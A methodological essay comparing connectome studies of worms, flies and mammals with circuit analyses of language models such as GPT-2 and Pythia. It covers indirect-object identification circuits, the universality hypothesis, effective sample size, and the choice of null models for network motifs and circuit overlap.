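Suppose someone reports that two models' circuits for indirect object identification (IOI) overlap by 0.45. The models probably differ if both circuits were extracted with the same prompts and method, and if repeating the extraction on new samples of sentences produces circuits that overlap by 0.9 within each model. If the two extractions used different prompts, the overlap might be 0.45 even between two analyses of the same model.

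None of these studies sets out a full procedure for comparing models, but one follows from the fly work. Analyse models $A$ and $B$ under the same range of settings (samples, prompt versions and methods), and write $C_{A,s}$ for the circuit of model $A$ under setting $s$. Then compare

$$W=\operatorname*{mean}_{s\neq t} J(C_{A,s},C_{A,t}) \quad\text{with}\quad X=\operatorname*{mean}_{s\neq t} J(C_{A,s},C_{B,t}),$$

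where $J$ is the Jaccard overlap, and calculate $W$ for model $B$ too. The models differ, in this structural sense, to the extent that $X$ falls below both values of $W$. The condition $s\neq t$ has to hold in both averages. If the two models share a setting while the within-model circuits come from different ones, $X$ gains an unfair advantage. The mean alone is not enough either, since a handful of settings can produce a gap by chance, so the spread of the overlaps matters too.

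A high $X$ also needs a baseline, because circuits for unrelated tasks can overlap heavily. Repeating the calculation with an unrelated task in model $B$ provides one. In Gemma 2 2B, that baseline would be so high for component circuits that the comparison could show very little. Unequal circuit sizes also limit overlap. If one circuit has twice as many edges as the other, their overlap cannot exceed 0.5, even when the larger contains all of the smaller. This resembles the density difference between the two sides of the larva. The simplest correction is to keep the same number of edges in both circuits.

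For independently trained models, the researcher also has to match heads or units before calculating $X$, and every wrong match lowers $X$. Within one model the true matches are known, so matching errors don't lower $W$. The comparison would be fairer if the researcher hid the labels and ran the same matching algorithm on two analyses of one model before calculating $W$.

The reliability curve for fly edges would also be easy to reproduce for a model. One could record how often each edge reappears across settings, plot that against the edge's score, and find the score above which 90% of edges reappear. Two models could then be compared on the edges above that score. This would compare only the reliable part of each circuit, and as in the fly, the weaker edges might still matter to the behaviour.

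All of this measures variation between analyses. Variation between flies corresponds to variation between training runs, but Li and Subramani, Rai and colleagues, and Punzo and colleagues each had only one run of every model. Li and Subramani followed one model, OLMo-2-1B, through its training, somewhat as Witvliet and colleagues followed worms through development. Its component circuits were most consistent across examples in the first 32 billion tokens and became less consistent later, but this still compares one individual with itself at several ages. Bali and colleagues trained the same small models up to 50 times, but they compared attention heads, not circuits.

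Without repeated training runs, a researcher can show that two particular models differ but cannot attribute the difference to their architecture or training data, because a new random seed might have changed the circuit as much. Small models take little enough compute that researchers can train several with each recipe. Separate runs of the largest models are rarely available, so claims about what a recipe produces will often rest on a single model, just as claims based on most connectomes rest on a single specimen.

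## What shared wiring across species or models shows

When two species have the same connection, biologists often infer that the connection matters. The inference rests on three premises:

1. Both species have the structure.
2. It had the opportunity to change after their lineages separated.
3. It stayed the same, or arose more than once, because some function needs it.

AI researchers make a similar argument when they find one circuit in several models and conclude that models in general solve the task that way. Any premise of the argument can be false, for brains as well as for models.

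### When conservation is evidence of function

Whether two species share a structure depends on how much detail the description includes. Flies and locusts both track their head direction with a circuit that contains inhibitory neurons called Delta7. *The head direction circuit of two insect species* reports that in both insects, each Delta7 neuron sends output to two or three compartments of one brain region, with seven compartments between them. In the fly, the neuron receives input in all the remaining compartments, but in the locust it receives input in only some of them. The two species therefore share the cell type and its output pattern but not its input pattern.

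A property can also be so general that we would expect many networks to share it. Suarez, Yovel and colleagues, in *A connectomics-based taxonomy of mammals*, used MRI to map the large-scale brain networks of 124 mammal species. All of these are small-world networks, with tight local clusters and short paths between distant regions. Many engineered networks are small-world too, so the property is weak evidence about what mammal brains in particular need.

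A simple calculation shows why the opportunity to change matters. Suppose that no function depends on a certain connection, and that each lineage loses connections of this kind at a constant rate $\lambda$. If two species separated $T$ years ago, the probability that both still have it is

$$e^{-2\lambda T}.$$

If half of useless connections disappear every billion years, two species that separated 100 million years ago will both keep a given one 87% of the time, so finding it in both is almost no evidence that it matters. If half disappear every 50 million years, the probability is only one in sixteen, and finding it in both is good evidence. Nobody knows these rates for synapses, but the amount of change in the surrounding wiring gives a rough idea.

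Even a connection that could easily have changed may have persisted without any behaviour depending on it. If two neurons still grow side by side, they will keep touching and may keep forming synapses. A shared structure can also have different functions in different species.

### Laurent's case for convergence

Inheritance can't explain similarities that evolved independently. Laurent (2016), in *Connectomics*, argues that these convergent cases are especially useful because they separate the algorithm from the details of its implementation. For example, some insect neurons detect approaching objects by multiplying signals, and neurons in the thalamus of birds do something equivalent. The last common ancestor of insects and birds was probably a kind of worm that lived 530 to 580 million years ago. It had neither an insect's optic lobes nor a bird's visual thalamus, so the computation seems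 to have evolved twice.

Another of Laurent's examples is a rule by which synapses change strength depending on the relative timing of two neurons' signals. The rule is very similar in locusts and vertebrates, although the locust synapses may use a different neurotransmitter. If so, the rule doesn't depend on the transmitter. Comparing two closely related species could not have shown this, because they would have inherited the rule and the transmitter together.

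Laurent admits that clear cases are rare, and these examples are shared computations, not shared wiring diagrams. The review *Connectomics and the neural basis of behaviour* mentions an example closer to shared wiring, a ring-shaped network in zebrafish that resembles the fly's. Two lineages may also converge on a solution because it is the easiest one to build out of neurons, even if others would work as well.

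### Two worms, 100 million years apart

Cook and colleagues compared two adult *P. pacificus* with ten *C. elegans* that ranged from young larvae to adults, after matching the neurons mainly by position and shape. They called a connection shared only if all twelve worms had it, and specific to one species if every worm of that species had it and no worm of the other did.

These rules are strict. If each worm of either species had a given connection with the same probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of wrongly classing the connection as specific to *P. pacificus* would be $p^2(1-p)^{10}$, which never exceeds 0.45%. The same limit applies to wrongly classing it as specific to *C. elegans*. However, the rules leave the many connections that vary between individuals out of all three groups.

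About 88% of neuron classes have at least one shared connection, and about 96% have at least one that is specific to a species. Because a single connection is enough to count towards either figure, a better measure of how much has changed is the share of each neuron's connections that are species-specific, which averages 11% in *C. elegans* and 5% in *P. pacificus*. The remaining connections are not all shared, since adult neurons that touch in every sample are rarely connected in every sample. Cook and colleagues randomly rewired the networks 10,000 times, keeping each neuron's number of connections, and found that the real networks shared more connections than the randomised ones.

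The wiring clearly could have diverged between the two species. Only about 30% of *P. pacificus* genes have a one-to-one counterpart in *C. elegans*, and some neurons have quite different partners. For example, the FLP neuron, which senses harsh touch to the head, connects in *C. elegans* to a neuron that drives backward movement. In *P. pacificus* it has lost that connection and gained one to a neuron that drives forward movement, which might suit a predator that touches its prey head first.

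It is harder to show that the rest of the shared wiring persists because of its function. Contact between neurons is more conserved than synapses are, and a statistical model fitted to the relationship between contact and connection in *C. elegans* also predicted the connections of *P. pacificus* accurately. Much of the shared wiring could therefore exist because the neurons still lie next to the same neighbours. Losing a connection also does not necessarily change behaviour. For example, the neuron ASH triggers withdrawal from harmful stimuli in both species, even though its direct targets differ between them.

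A comparison of only two species usually cannot show which one has changed. Cook and colleagues could tell for the neuron AVH, which *P. pacificus* lacks, because they also filmed the embryos of two more distantly related roundworms. Both showed the *C. elegans* pattern of cell division, so the neuron was probably lost in the *P. pacificus* lineage. Those two worms have no connectomes, so the same comparison cannot be made for synapses.

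### Two fly larvae with different diets

In *Cross-species comparative connectomics reveals the evolution of an olfactory circuit*, Roberts, Giez and colleagues compared two much closer relatives, *Drosophila melanogaster*, which breeds on many kinds of fruit, and *Drosophila erecta*, which breeds on pandan fruit. They examined the antennal lobe, the brain's first relay for smell, in one larva of each species. Larvae have only 21 olfactory sensory neurons, so the whole circuit is small enough to compare synapse by synapse.

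The two larvae had the same types of neuron in the same numbers, and the connections among interneurons were very similar. But the balance of excitation and inhibition differed systematically in the pathways that carry smell signals onwards. Some neurons had changed more than others, and a single neuron could have both conserved and changed kinds of synapse. Roberts and colleagues interpret the stable part as a core circuit that smell requires, and the changes as adaptations to each species' way of life.

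Alexander Bates, a neurobiologist at Harvard, objected in The Transmitter's *Cross-species connectome comparison shows uneven olfactory circuit evolution in flies* that two connectomes are not enough to tell whether a difference is between species or just between individuals. He would have measured variation within each species first. The team did compare the left and right sides of each larva, which can reveal wiring errors on only one side but would miss anything that affects both, such as the adult fly's surplus of Kenyon cells.

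Bates's objection weakens the evidence for the differences more than the evidence for the similarities. Individual variation could produce a false difference between species, but it is unlikely to give two larvae the same neuron types and numbers by chance. However, the similarities may exist only because such closely related species have not had enough time to diverge. The core circuit is therefore a hypothesis, which Lucia Prieto-Godino, who led the study, wants to test on more distant species.

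### Male and female flies

Male and female flies carry nearly the same genes, so shared wiring is expected and is only weak evidence that the wiring is necessary. The differences are more informative here. Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2026), in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*, compared a male's brain with the female brain that Dorkenwald and colleagues had mapped. The published paper lists 8,069 cell types that are the same in both sexes, 138 dimorphic types, 289 found only in males and 71 found only in females. "Dimorphic" here means that a type exists in both sexes but differs in shape, whereas Matsliah and colleagues used the word for differences in wiring.

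The MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology, which co-led the project, reports in *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026) that just under 5% of the male's brain neurons are sex-specific or dimorphic, but 12% show differences in wiring. In the female the figures are under 3% and 4%. The second figure is higher because a neuron that looks the same in both sexes can still connect to a partner that differs. Neurons called vpoEN, for example, respond to courtship song in both sexes. In females they excite a neuron that opens the vaginal plate for mating. Males lack that neuron, so vpoEN cannot play the same role in them. Their vpoEN cells connect to one of the P1 neurons, a group that promotes courtship and aggression.

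In the 2025 preprint of the study, the team explains how it looked for differences between connections. It ignored weak connections, corrected for the overall difference in synapse counts, and calculated for each pair of cell types $i$ and $j$ a statistic proportional to

$$\frac{\bar w^{\,\text{male}}_{ij}-\bar w^{\,\text{female}}_{ij}}{s_{ij}},$$

where $\bar w$ is the average number of synapses over the two sides of a brain and $s_{ij}$ measures how much the sides differ within each sex. A connection stands out if the sexes differ by much more than the two sides of one fly.

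Even with this precaution, the test flagged about 72,000 connections between types that look the same in both sexes, nearly twice as many as for male-specific and dimorphic types together. The team reviewed the 500 types that appeared most often among the 72,000 and reclassified fewer than five. Most of the apparent differences came from segmentation errors or from cell types that the two datasets defined differently, so the team discarded all 72,000. This was reasonable, but it would also have removed any real sex difference in the connections between neurons that have the same shape in both sexes. The preprint put the share of neurons with wiring differences at 18% in the male central brain and 8% in the female, so the published figures of 12% and 4% probably depend on the method of analysis.

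Two of the team's observations also bear on the larval study. First, one visual neuron was missing from the male's right optic lobe but present in the left, the kind of accident that a left-right comparison catches. Second, neurons in the adult male's antennal lobe seemed to receive more input from smell neurons and less from local interneurons than the female's did. But a second female brain, the hemibrain, resembled the male, so the difference very likely came from how the first female's brain was imaged and segmented. Berg and colleagues note that such technical errors tend to affect both sides of a brain, so comparing the sides would not reveal them. The larval result is also a shift in the balance of inputs in the antennal lobe, so a second *D. erecta* larva would be a valuable check on it.

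### The universality hypothesis

The universality hypothesis is AI's counterpart to the argument from conservation. It holds that separately trained models learn the same features and circuits when their tasks are similar. Chris Olah and colleagues proposed it in 2020 after studying image classifiers. In 2023 Bilal Chughtai and colleagues tested it on small networks trained to combine the elements of mathematical groups. The networks all used the same general method, but the components of it that they learned varied from run to run.

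Barez and colleagues distinguish weak from strong universality. Weak universality means that models converge on the same algorithms or patterns of computation, even if they represent them differently. Strong universality would mean that they also share fine-grained mechanisms, so a detailed finding about one model would probably apply to others.

Comparing single neurons across models tests the strong version of the universality claim. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, ran 100 million tokens through five GPT-2 models trained from different random seeds and correlated the activity of every pair of neurons across models. With so many pairs, some high correlations will arise by chance. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) explains that the baseline is a neuron's best correlation with random mixtures of the second model's neurons, and that the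 neuron counts as universal only if its correlations with its real matches exceed this baseline by a set margin.

Gurnee and colleagues found that 1–5% of neurons are universal, meaning that they have close counterparts in the other training runs. Most of these have a clear interpretation and belong to a few families, such as neurons that switch off attention heads and neurons that adjust the model's confidence in its next token. Neurons that adjust confidence also exist in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma and Llama models. In the worm comparison, by contrast, nearly every neuron has a counterpart, and the differences lie in the connections.

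Much of the work from 2026 asks what exactly recurs. Wilam measured how much of a code model's response to each grammatical element is specific to that element and not just to its keyword. The elements ranked similarly in Qwen and DeepSeek, with correlations of 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The two models differed in which layers were involved and in how the response builds up from layer to layer. Wilam concludes that universality applies to what a model represents and not to how it organises the computation. The shared ranking may come from the languages themselves, because the elements that score low tend to be those whose keywords have many other uses, which any model that learns Python has to handle.

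*Beyond Patching* (2026) obtained a similar result by grouping a dozen tasks according to the circuitry they share. The groups in GPT-2 small reappeared in Pythia-160M with one task reassigned, but the parts that serve all tasks were in different places. Pythia's were concentrated in layers 9 and 10, and its first five layers contained nothing specific to any task or group.

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) proposes a more precise version of the hypothesis, in which two models share features if some rotation of one model's internal coordinates aligns its features with the other's. Experiments on small transformers, up to Pythia-70M, are consistent with this. But a rotation can map any set of mutually perpendicular directions onto any other set of the same size, even if the directions represent unrelated things. A good match is therefore informative only if it also holds for features that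 the researcher did not use to find the rotation.

### The same task in GPT-2 and Pythia

Researchers have mainly used indirect-object identification (IOI) to test whether whole circuits recur. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) extracted circuits for this task from the Pythia models, using published copies saved at 154 points during training. The models they studied had 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

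Individual heads changed function during training. In Pythia-160M, one head became a Name Mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion, while other heads took over and performance held steady. To test whether the algorithm also changed, Tigges and colleagues measured how much of each step's effect came from the expected type of head. The share stayed above 70% for the last step, in which heads write the answer, and was generally above 50% for the earlier steps. It didn't shift dramatically in any model once the circuit had formed. The same algorithm also appeared in models of different sizes, with small exceptions. For instance, the circuit in Pythia-160M lacks the heads that larger models use to detect repeated names directly.

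GPT-2 performs the task somewhat differently. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, cite Jack Merullo and colleagues' earlier finding that GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium use the same circuit. Sun and Toneva's test for a shared algorithm also gave high scores within each family (0.73 and 0.92) and a low score between the families (0.13).

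The circuits differ partly in their Negative Name Mover Heads. In GPT-2 these heads work against the right name, but Tigges and colleagues found that in Pythia they lower the wrong name's score, which helps. Yet both families also have Name Movers, and S-Inhibition Heads that steer them. The circuits are similar when described as a sequence of steps but different when described by what each type of head contributes, the same ambiguity as with the Delta7 neurons. Since both families can do the task, it cannot require the finer details in which they differ.

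The IOI circuit can also differ between models with nearly the same architecture. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) searched five versions of GPT-2 small, which a Stanford group had trained with the same recipe but different seeds, for the smallest set of heads that reaches a given score on IOI. At a threshold of 0.95, the Stanford models needed two or three heads. In OpenAI's GPT-2 small, no pair of heads scores above 0.466. OpenAI's model was trained on different data and scales its attention slightly differently.

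*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) searched three larger models for the types of attention pattern known from the GPT-2 circuit and found that the task does not necessarily depend on a head with the expected pattern. The worm neuron URB, whose function appears to have changed, is a similar warning. The study also found that GPT-2 small ranked the right name above the wrong one only 57% of the time on the study's prompts, compared with 99.3% on those of Wang and colleagues. Researchers should therefore check that both models can do the task on the chosen prompts before comparing how they do it.

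### Why ten species are not ten data points

Suppose ten species have a certain connection and hunt moving prey, and ten others do neither. If the first ten all descend from one hunting ancestor that happened to have the connection, and the others from one ancestor without it, the twenty species provide only two independent cases for a link between the connection and hunting. The biologist Joseph Felsenstein made this point in 1985, and it changed how biologists compare species.

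Suarez and colleagues found that the brain networks of two mammals from the same order, such as two primates or two rodents, differ less on average than those of mammals from different orders (0.43 against 0.55 on their main measure). The two ranges overlap a good deal. A randomly chosen pair from different orders differs more than a randomly chosen pair from the same order 68% of the time.

Statisticians can express the loss as an effective sample size. If $n$ cases all have the same correlation $\rho$ with one another, an average over them is only as reliable as an average over

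$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent cases. With five cases and a correlation of 0.8, this is about 1.2. Adding more cases of the same kind can never raise it above $1/\rho$, or 1.25.

Felsenstein's remedy was to analyse differences between closely related species or groups, since each difference arose after the two had separated. With a family tree of three species, one can often also tell which lineage changed, which Roberts and colleagues could not do with two. Ellis, Bervoets and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of connectivity architecture in the Drosophila mushroom body*, used such a tree to compare the smell circuits of three closely related fly species that seek different odours.

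### Twins, relatives and independent origins among models

AI models have the same problem, although their relationships do not form a simple tree. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that the Pythia models share their architecture and training setup, so their results may not hold for other families. The models also learned from the same data. Finding the same IOI algorithm in five sizes of Pythia is therefore much weaker evidence of universality than finding it in five unrelated models would be. Nobody has estimated $\rho$ for circuits, so the effective number is unknown.

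The table sorts the main kinds of comparison by what the models share. The biological counterparts are an inference from the two literatures.

| Comparison | What the models share | Biological counterpart | What a shared circuit suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model and its fine-tuned copy | Starting weights | Parent and offspring | Later training did not remove it |
| One recipe, different seeds | Data, architecture, settings | Identical twins | The recipe produces it reliably |
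| Different sizes in one family | Data and most of the design | Close relatives | It does not depend on size |
| A model and one trained on its outputs | The first model's behaviour | Relatives, with no exact counterpart | The second may have acquired it from the first |
| Separate families of transformers | The general design, some of the data | Distant relatives | It survives changes of data and detail |
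| Different architectures and separate data | The task | Independent origins | The task itself favours it |

Structures shared by models trained from different seeds are convergent, but because the models were trained under identical conditions, the data, architecture or training method could explain the similarity as easily as the task. Laurent's insects and birds, by contrast, differ in nearly everything except the problem they had to solve. The five models of Gurnee and colleagues, the five Stanford models and the repeated runs by Bali and colleagues are all sets of models trained from different seeds. Such sets are useful for measuring normal variation, but they can't show that a task requires a circuit. If a structure differs even between these models, however, that rules out the strong form of universality for that structure.

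*Universality of LLM mechanisms across scale and diversity*, a conference talk, describes 1.7-billion-parameter models that differ only in their random seed, the order of their training data or the part of the data used to train them. Their outputs became more similar as training went on. This is also a comparison of closely matched models, and similar outputs do not establish similar mechanisms.

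Distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another's outputs, falls between inheritance and convergence. The student receives none of the teacher's weights, but it doesn't learn the original task independently either. Text written by AI models is now common on the web, so even models from unconnected companies may have learned partly from the same predecessors. GPT-2 and most of Pythia's training data predate the spread of such text, so these older models are better than current ones for studying convergence.

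GPT-2 and Pythia, or Qwen and DeepSeek, are still distantly related because all four are transformers trained to predict the next token of human text or code. The three models in *Pattern Selectivity* allow a comparison similar to Felsenstein's contrasts. OLMo and OLMoE share a training corpus, but OLMoE sends each token through only a few of its many specialised subnetworks. The third model, Pythia, lacks such subnetworks, as OLMo does, but was trained on a different corpus. A circuit found in OLMo and OLMoE but not in Pythia would suggest that the data matters more than this part of the architecture, though three models with other small differences could not prove it.

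None of these comparisons involves fully independent origins. That would require a model that isn't a transformer, trained on separate data by people who had not copied the standard methods, and few such models are good enough at language to be worth comparing. AI researchers can also test whether a function needs a particular structure by repeating a model's training under changed conditions. For example, they could retrain a small model while penalising any head that behaves like a Name Mover, then see whether it still learns the task. If it does equally well with a different circuit, the original circuit is a common solution but not a necessary one.

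## Network motifs and the choice of a null model

Researchers can also compare two networks without pairing any nodes, by counting the small connection patterns in each. One such pattern is the feed-forward triangle, in which node X connects to Y and Z, and Y also connects to Z. A motif is a small pattern that occurs more often than in a chosen set of randomised networks, and that set is the null model. The usual score is

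$$z=\frac{N_{\text{obs}}-\bar N_{\text{null}}}{\sigma_{\text{null}}},$$

where $N_{\text{obs}}$ is the number of copies in the real network, and $\bar N_{\text{null}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{null}}$ are the mean and standard deviation of the number in the randomised ones.

Suppose a network has 40 feed-forward triangles. One null model keeps each node's number of incoming and outgoing edges and otherwise rewires at random. The rewired networks have 10 triangles on average, with a standard deviation of 5, so $z=(40-10)/5=6$. Random rewiring of this kind would almost never produce 40 triangles. A second null model also preserves wiring distance, by exchanging short connections only for other short ones. Its networks have 35 triangles on average, again with a standard deviation of 5, so $z$ is only 1. The tendency of neighbours to connect therefore accounts for about 25 of the 30 extra triangles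 in the first comparison.

### Triangles in the worm

Milo and colleagues (*Network Motifs*, 2002) searched for all 13 ways of connecting three nodes, and all 199 ways of connecting four, in networks ranging from gene regulation to electronic circuits. Their randomised networks kept each node's number of incoming and outgoing edges. When they tested four-node patterns, they also kept the number of each three-node pattern, so that a larger pattern would not count as a motif merely because it contained a common smaller one. For *C. elegans*, they used 252 neurons and the 509 connections with at least five synapses.

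| Pattern | Worm | Randomised networks | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward triangle | 125 | 90 ± 10 | 3.7 |
| Bi-fan (two nodes each connect to the same two others) | 127 | 55 ± 13 | 5.3 |
| Bi-parallel (one node connects to two, and both connect to a fourth) | 227 | 35 ± 10 | 20 |

The first two are also motifs in the gene networks of a bacterium and of yeast. Milo and colleagues suggested that both kinds of network need them to process information. If Z responds only when X and Y are both active, and Y is slow to become active, the triangle filters out brief signals and passes on lasting ones. Many of the worm's triangles start at sensory neurons, where such a filter would be useful.

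The biologists who mapped the worm in 1986 had already noticed its many triangles and suspected that they arose because neurons in the same neighbourhood connect heavily with one another. Artzy-Randrup and colleagues (2004), in *Comment on "Network Motifs"*, showed that this could be enough to produce such patterns. They placed 900 nodes on a grid and connected them at random, with a probability that fell with distance. The rule favoured no particular pattern, yet all three of the worm's motifs scored above 2 when the team compared this network with 2,000 randomised versions that ignored distance. The team also grew networks by two rules under which new nodes were more likely to connect to well-connected ones. One rule produced too many feed-forward triangles and the other too few, although neither selected for what triangles do.

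Milo, Itzkovitz and colleagues (2004), in *Response to comment on "network motifs"*, replied in the same issue of *Science*. Two members of the group worked out the mathematics of local wiring in a separate paper, *Subgraphs and network motifs in geometric networks*. Part of it supports the critics. In a random network whose nodes have $k$ outgoing edges on average, the expected number of feed-forward triangles is about $k^3$, however many nodes there are. If connections instead have a typical range $R$ in $d$ dimensions, the number is proportional to

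$$\frac{N k^3}{R^d},$$

so it grows with the number of nodes $N$. Any large enough network with local wiring will therefore have triangle motifs when the null model ignores distance.

Itzkovitz and Alon nevertheless argue that geometry doesn't fully explain the worm's wiring. Local wiring without a preferred direction produces, on average, one three-node cycle for every three feed-forward triangles, regardless of the range of the connections or the number of spatial dimensions. The worm's strong connections contain 40 feed-forward triangles and no cycles. But a tendency for connections to run one way, for example from sensory to motor neurons, also eliminates cycles, so this test is less decisive than it looks.

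They also calculated the ratio of two four-node patterns, which is harder to explain by local wiring. Local wiring predicts a ratio of 2, or 0.8 if all connections run one way. The ratio is 0.84 among all the worm's connections, close to the one-way prediction, but 0.08 among the strong ones. Geometry with a directional bias therefore seems to account for the ratio among all connections, but not among the strong ones. Even a surplus that geometry can't explain doesn't prove that evolution selected the pattern for its function, since some other constraint on growth might produce it.

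### The whole fly brain

*Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2024) analysed a slightly earlier version of the female fly connectome, with 127,978 neurons and 2.6 million connections of at least five synapses. The probability that one neuron connects to another is 0.000161. But if A connects to B, the probability that B connects back, called reciprocity, is 0.138. This is about 860 times what independent connections would give, and well above the value in randomised networks that keep every neuron's number of connections.

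Neurons that are close together are also more likely to connect. About 71% of connections join neurons within 50 micrometres of each other, although fewer than 3% of pairs are that close. Lin and colleagues therefore built a null model with one connection probability for close pairs, 0.00418, and a lower one for distant pairs. Because the model draws each connection independently, its expected reciprocity cannot exceed 0.00418, and the real value is 33 times that. So closeness on this scale does not explain why so many connections run both ways. The model is coarse, however, because it gives two neurons whose branches touch the same probability of connecting as two that are 49 micrometres apart. A stricter null model would allow connections only between neurons that touch.

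For three-node patterns, Lin and colleagues used null models that ignore distance. The three simplest patterns, with only two one-way connections, were rarer than expected, and all the others were more common. The degree-preserving null model also doesn't hold the number of reciprocal pairs fixed. Wegner (2014) explains in *Subgraph covers* that most studies don't fix the counts of smaller patterns, because doing so soon takes too much computation. As a result, most patterns that contain an enriched smaller pattern are counted as motifs too. This could explain much of the surplus of fly patterns that include reciprocal pairs, but not the surplus of feed-forward triangles or one-way cycles, which include none.

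Whether a motif is more common than expected also depends on where one draws the boundary of the network. One-way cycles of three neurons are more common than expected in the whole brain but less common than expected in most individual brain regions. A likely reason is that the whole-brain null model rewires connections across regions that hardly communicate, which breaks up local clusters of every kind. This effect is much smaller within one region. Feed-forward triangles are enriched in most regions, but not in the fan-shaped body or the ellipsoid body, which help the fly keep track of its heading.

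### Comparing motifs between animals

Reciprocity and clustering (the chance that two partners of a neuron are connected to each other) are similar in the fly, both sexes of *C. elegans*, part of a larval zebrafish's hindbrain and part of a mouse's visual cortex. Lin and colleagues advise caution about such comparisons. Many neurons in the fish and mouse samples are cut off at the samples' edges. Experts have checked the worm's synapses one by one, while the fly data depend on automatic detection and a threshold that reduces 14.7 million connections to 2.6 million.

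Changing the threshold made little difference to the fly network's reciprocity and clustering. But applying the same threshold to every animal would not make the data comparable, because five synapses may mean different things in different species. *A Tutorial in Connectome Analysis* (Kaiser, 2011) describes the general dilemma. Networks cut at a common threshold have different numbers of edges, and giving them the same number requires a different threshold for each.

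Sometimes the null model produces most of a difference between species. One measure of how strongly a network is small-world is

$$S=\frac{C/C_{\text{rand}}}{\ell/\ell_{\text{rand}}},$$

where $C$ is the clustering, $\ell$ is the average number of steps between two nodes, and the subscript marks the values for a random network of the same density. Lin and colleagues give 141 for the fly and 3.21 for *C. elegans*. Since clustering is similar in the two animals, the gap must come largely from $C_{\text{rand}}$. The fly's network is so sparse that a random one like it has almost no clustering (0.0003), which makes the ratio enormous.

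Network size causes a similar problem for $z$, because the relative variation between random networks shrinks as networks grow. Lin and colleagues looked for a rich club in the fly, meaning a set of well-connected neurons that connect to one another more than chance predicts. The standard deviation in their null model was so small that they replaced the usual criterion with a fixed margin of 1% above random. They found that 30% of the fly's neurons belong to the club under that rule. The published figure for the worm is 4%, but it is based on a different cutoff.

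The motif differences between the two roundworms are hard to interpret. Cook and colleagues found that the patterns enriched in *C. elegans* were not enriched in *P. pacificus*. They found feed-forward triangles enriched only in *P. pacificus*, and speculate that direct, reliable signalling suits a predator. But Milo and colleagues had found the same triangle enriched in *C. elegans*. Milo and colleagues counted only connections with at least five synapses and included neurons outside the head, whereas Cook and colleagues studied only the brain. Either choice might explain the disagreement.

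Both studies used null models that ignore distance. In the worms, contact between neurons predicts much of the wiring, so a change in which neurons touch could change the number of triangles even if triangles as such had no function. Cook and colleagues have mapped the contacts in both species, so the test could be repeated with a null model that rewires connections only between neurons that touch. Age also needs controlling, because when the worm networks were grouped by overall statistics, the groups followed developmental stage more than species.

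### Motifs in a small trained network

An early attempt to find motifs in artificial networks ran into the same difficulty. In *Emergence of Network Motifs in Deep Neural Networks*, Zambra, Testolin and Maritan (2019) trained a four-layer classifier (31, 20, 10 and 4 units) on two artificial datasets, one with a hierarchy of categories and one with separate clusters. They tried three ways of setting the starting weights. After training, they treated weights near zero as missing edges, sorted the rest by sign and strength, and searched for patterns of four and six units.

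The same two four-unit patterns stood out for both datasets and all three initialization schemes. They also occur in the protein networks that carry signals inside cells, which led Zambra and colleagues to suggest that artificial neural networks and these protein networks process information in similar ways. But under two of the schemes, the patterns were already prominent before training. Networks also learned faster under those two schemes, which may be due to the patterns or only to the larger starting weights.

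Zambra and colleagues themselves raise the possibility that the layered design produces these patterns. This is plausible. Edges in such a network join only neighbouring layers, so it can't contain a triangle. With no edges removed, it contains 62,500 copies of the bi-parallel pattern, because every unit connects to every unit in the next layer. A null model that rewires edges without regard to layers would make patterns produced by the architecture look like results of learning.

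### Half a million triangles in GPT-2 small

In a transformer the design determines even more, since every component has an edge to every later one. Any three of GPT-2 small's 156 components therefore form a feed-forward triangle, unless two are attention heads in the same layer. The graph has 11,298 connected pairs, 503,932 triangles and no cycles. The architecture fixes these numbers, so training cannot change them. The usual count of about 32,000 edges is higher because it includes the model's input and output and counts each head's query, key and value inputs separately.

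A motif score for this graph would be either misleading or undefined. Ordinary degree-preserving rewiring would make some edges run backwards, which is impossible in the model, so the absence of cycles in the real graph would seem significant. If the null model preserves the order of the layers, every network in the null set is identical to the real one, because every permitted edge is already present. The standard deviation is then zero, which leaves the score undefined.

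Only the strengths of the edges, or the selection of which edges to keep, can carry information about what the model has learned. Even a selection will contain many triangles because of the model's design. Keeping 5% of the connected pairs at random would leave, on average, about $0.05^3\times 503{,}932\approx 63$ feed-forward triangles, so a circuit of that size with 60 triangles would be unremarkable.

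The answer also depends on what counts as an edge. Some methods draw edges only between features in neighbouring layers, so their graphs, like the small classifier, cannot contain triangles. The underlying transformer has the same connections however the edges are drawn.

### A similarity score without a baseline

In *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models*, Uddin, Alam and Pasha (2026) report how much whole circuits resemble each other across model families. They searched GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models for circuits made of features. They trained relatives of sparse autoencoders on each model, linked features in neighbouring layers by how strongly one affects the next, and used another network to pick out the circuit. They then matched features between models by the similarity of their responses and calculated the Jaccard overlap of the circuits' edges.

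For arithmetic with remainders, the text gives a structural similarity of 52–82% across the three families, but the table of results gives 68–82%. The 52% is from a pronoun-resolution task, and the range for all tasks is 38–82%.

| Models compared | Arithmetic | Factual questions | Pronouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 and Pythia | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| GPT-2 and Llama | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| Pythia and Llama | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
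| Llama-7B and Llama-70B | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.67 |

Uddin and colleagues report no null model for these scores, and the overlap expected by chance could be substantial. Their arithmetic circuit in GPT-2 small has 49 features and 341 edges. If edges run only between neighbouring layers, 49 features can have at most 600, so the share of possible edges present, $q$, is at least 57%. If another model's circuit had the same 49 features after matching and 341 edges chosen at random, the expected overlap between the two would be $q/(2-q)$, or at least 0.40. This minimum is lower for larger circuits, about 0.21 for Llama-7B, but the actual overlap expected by chance depends on how the features are spread over the layers.

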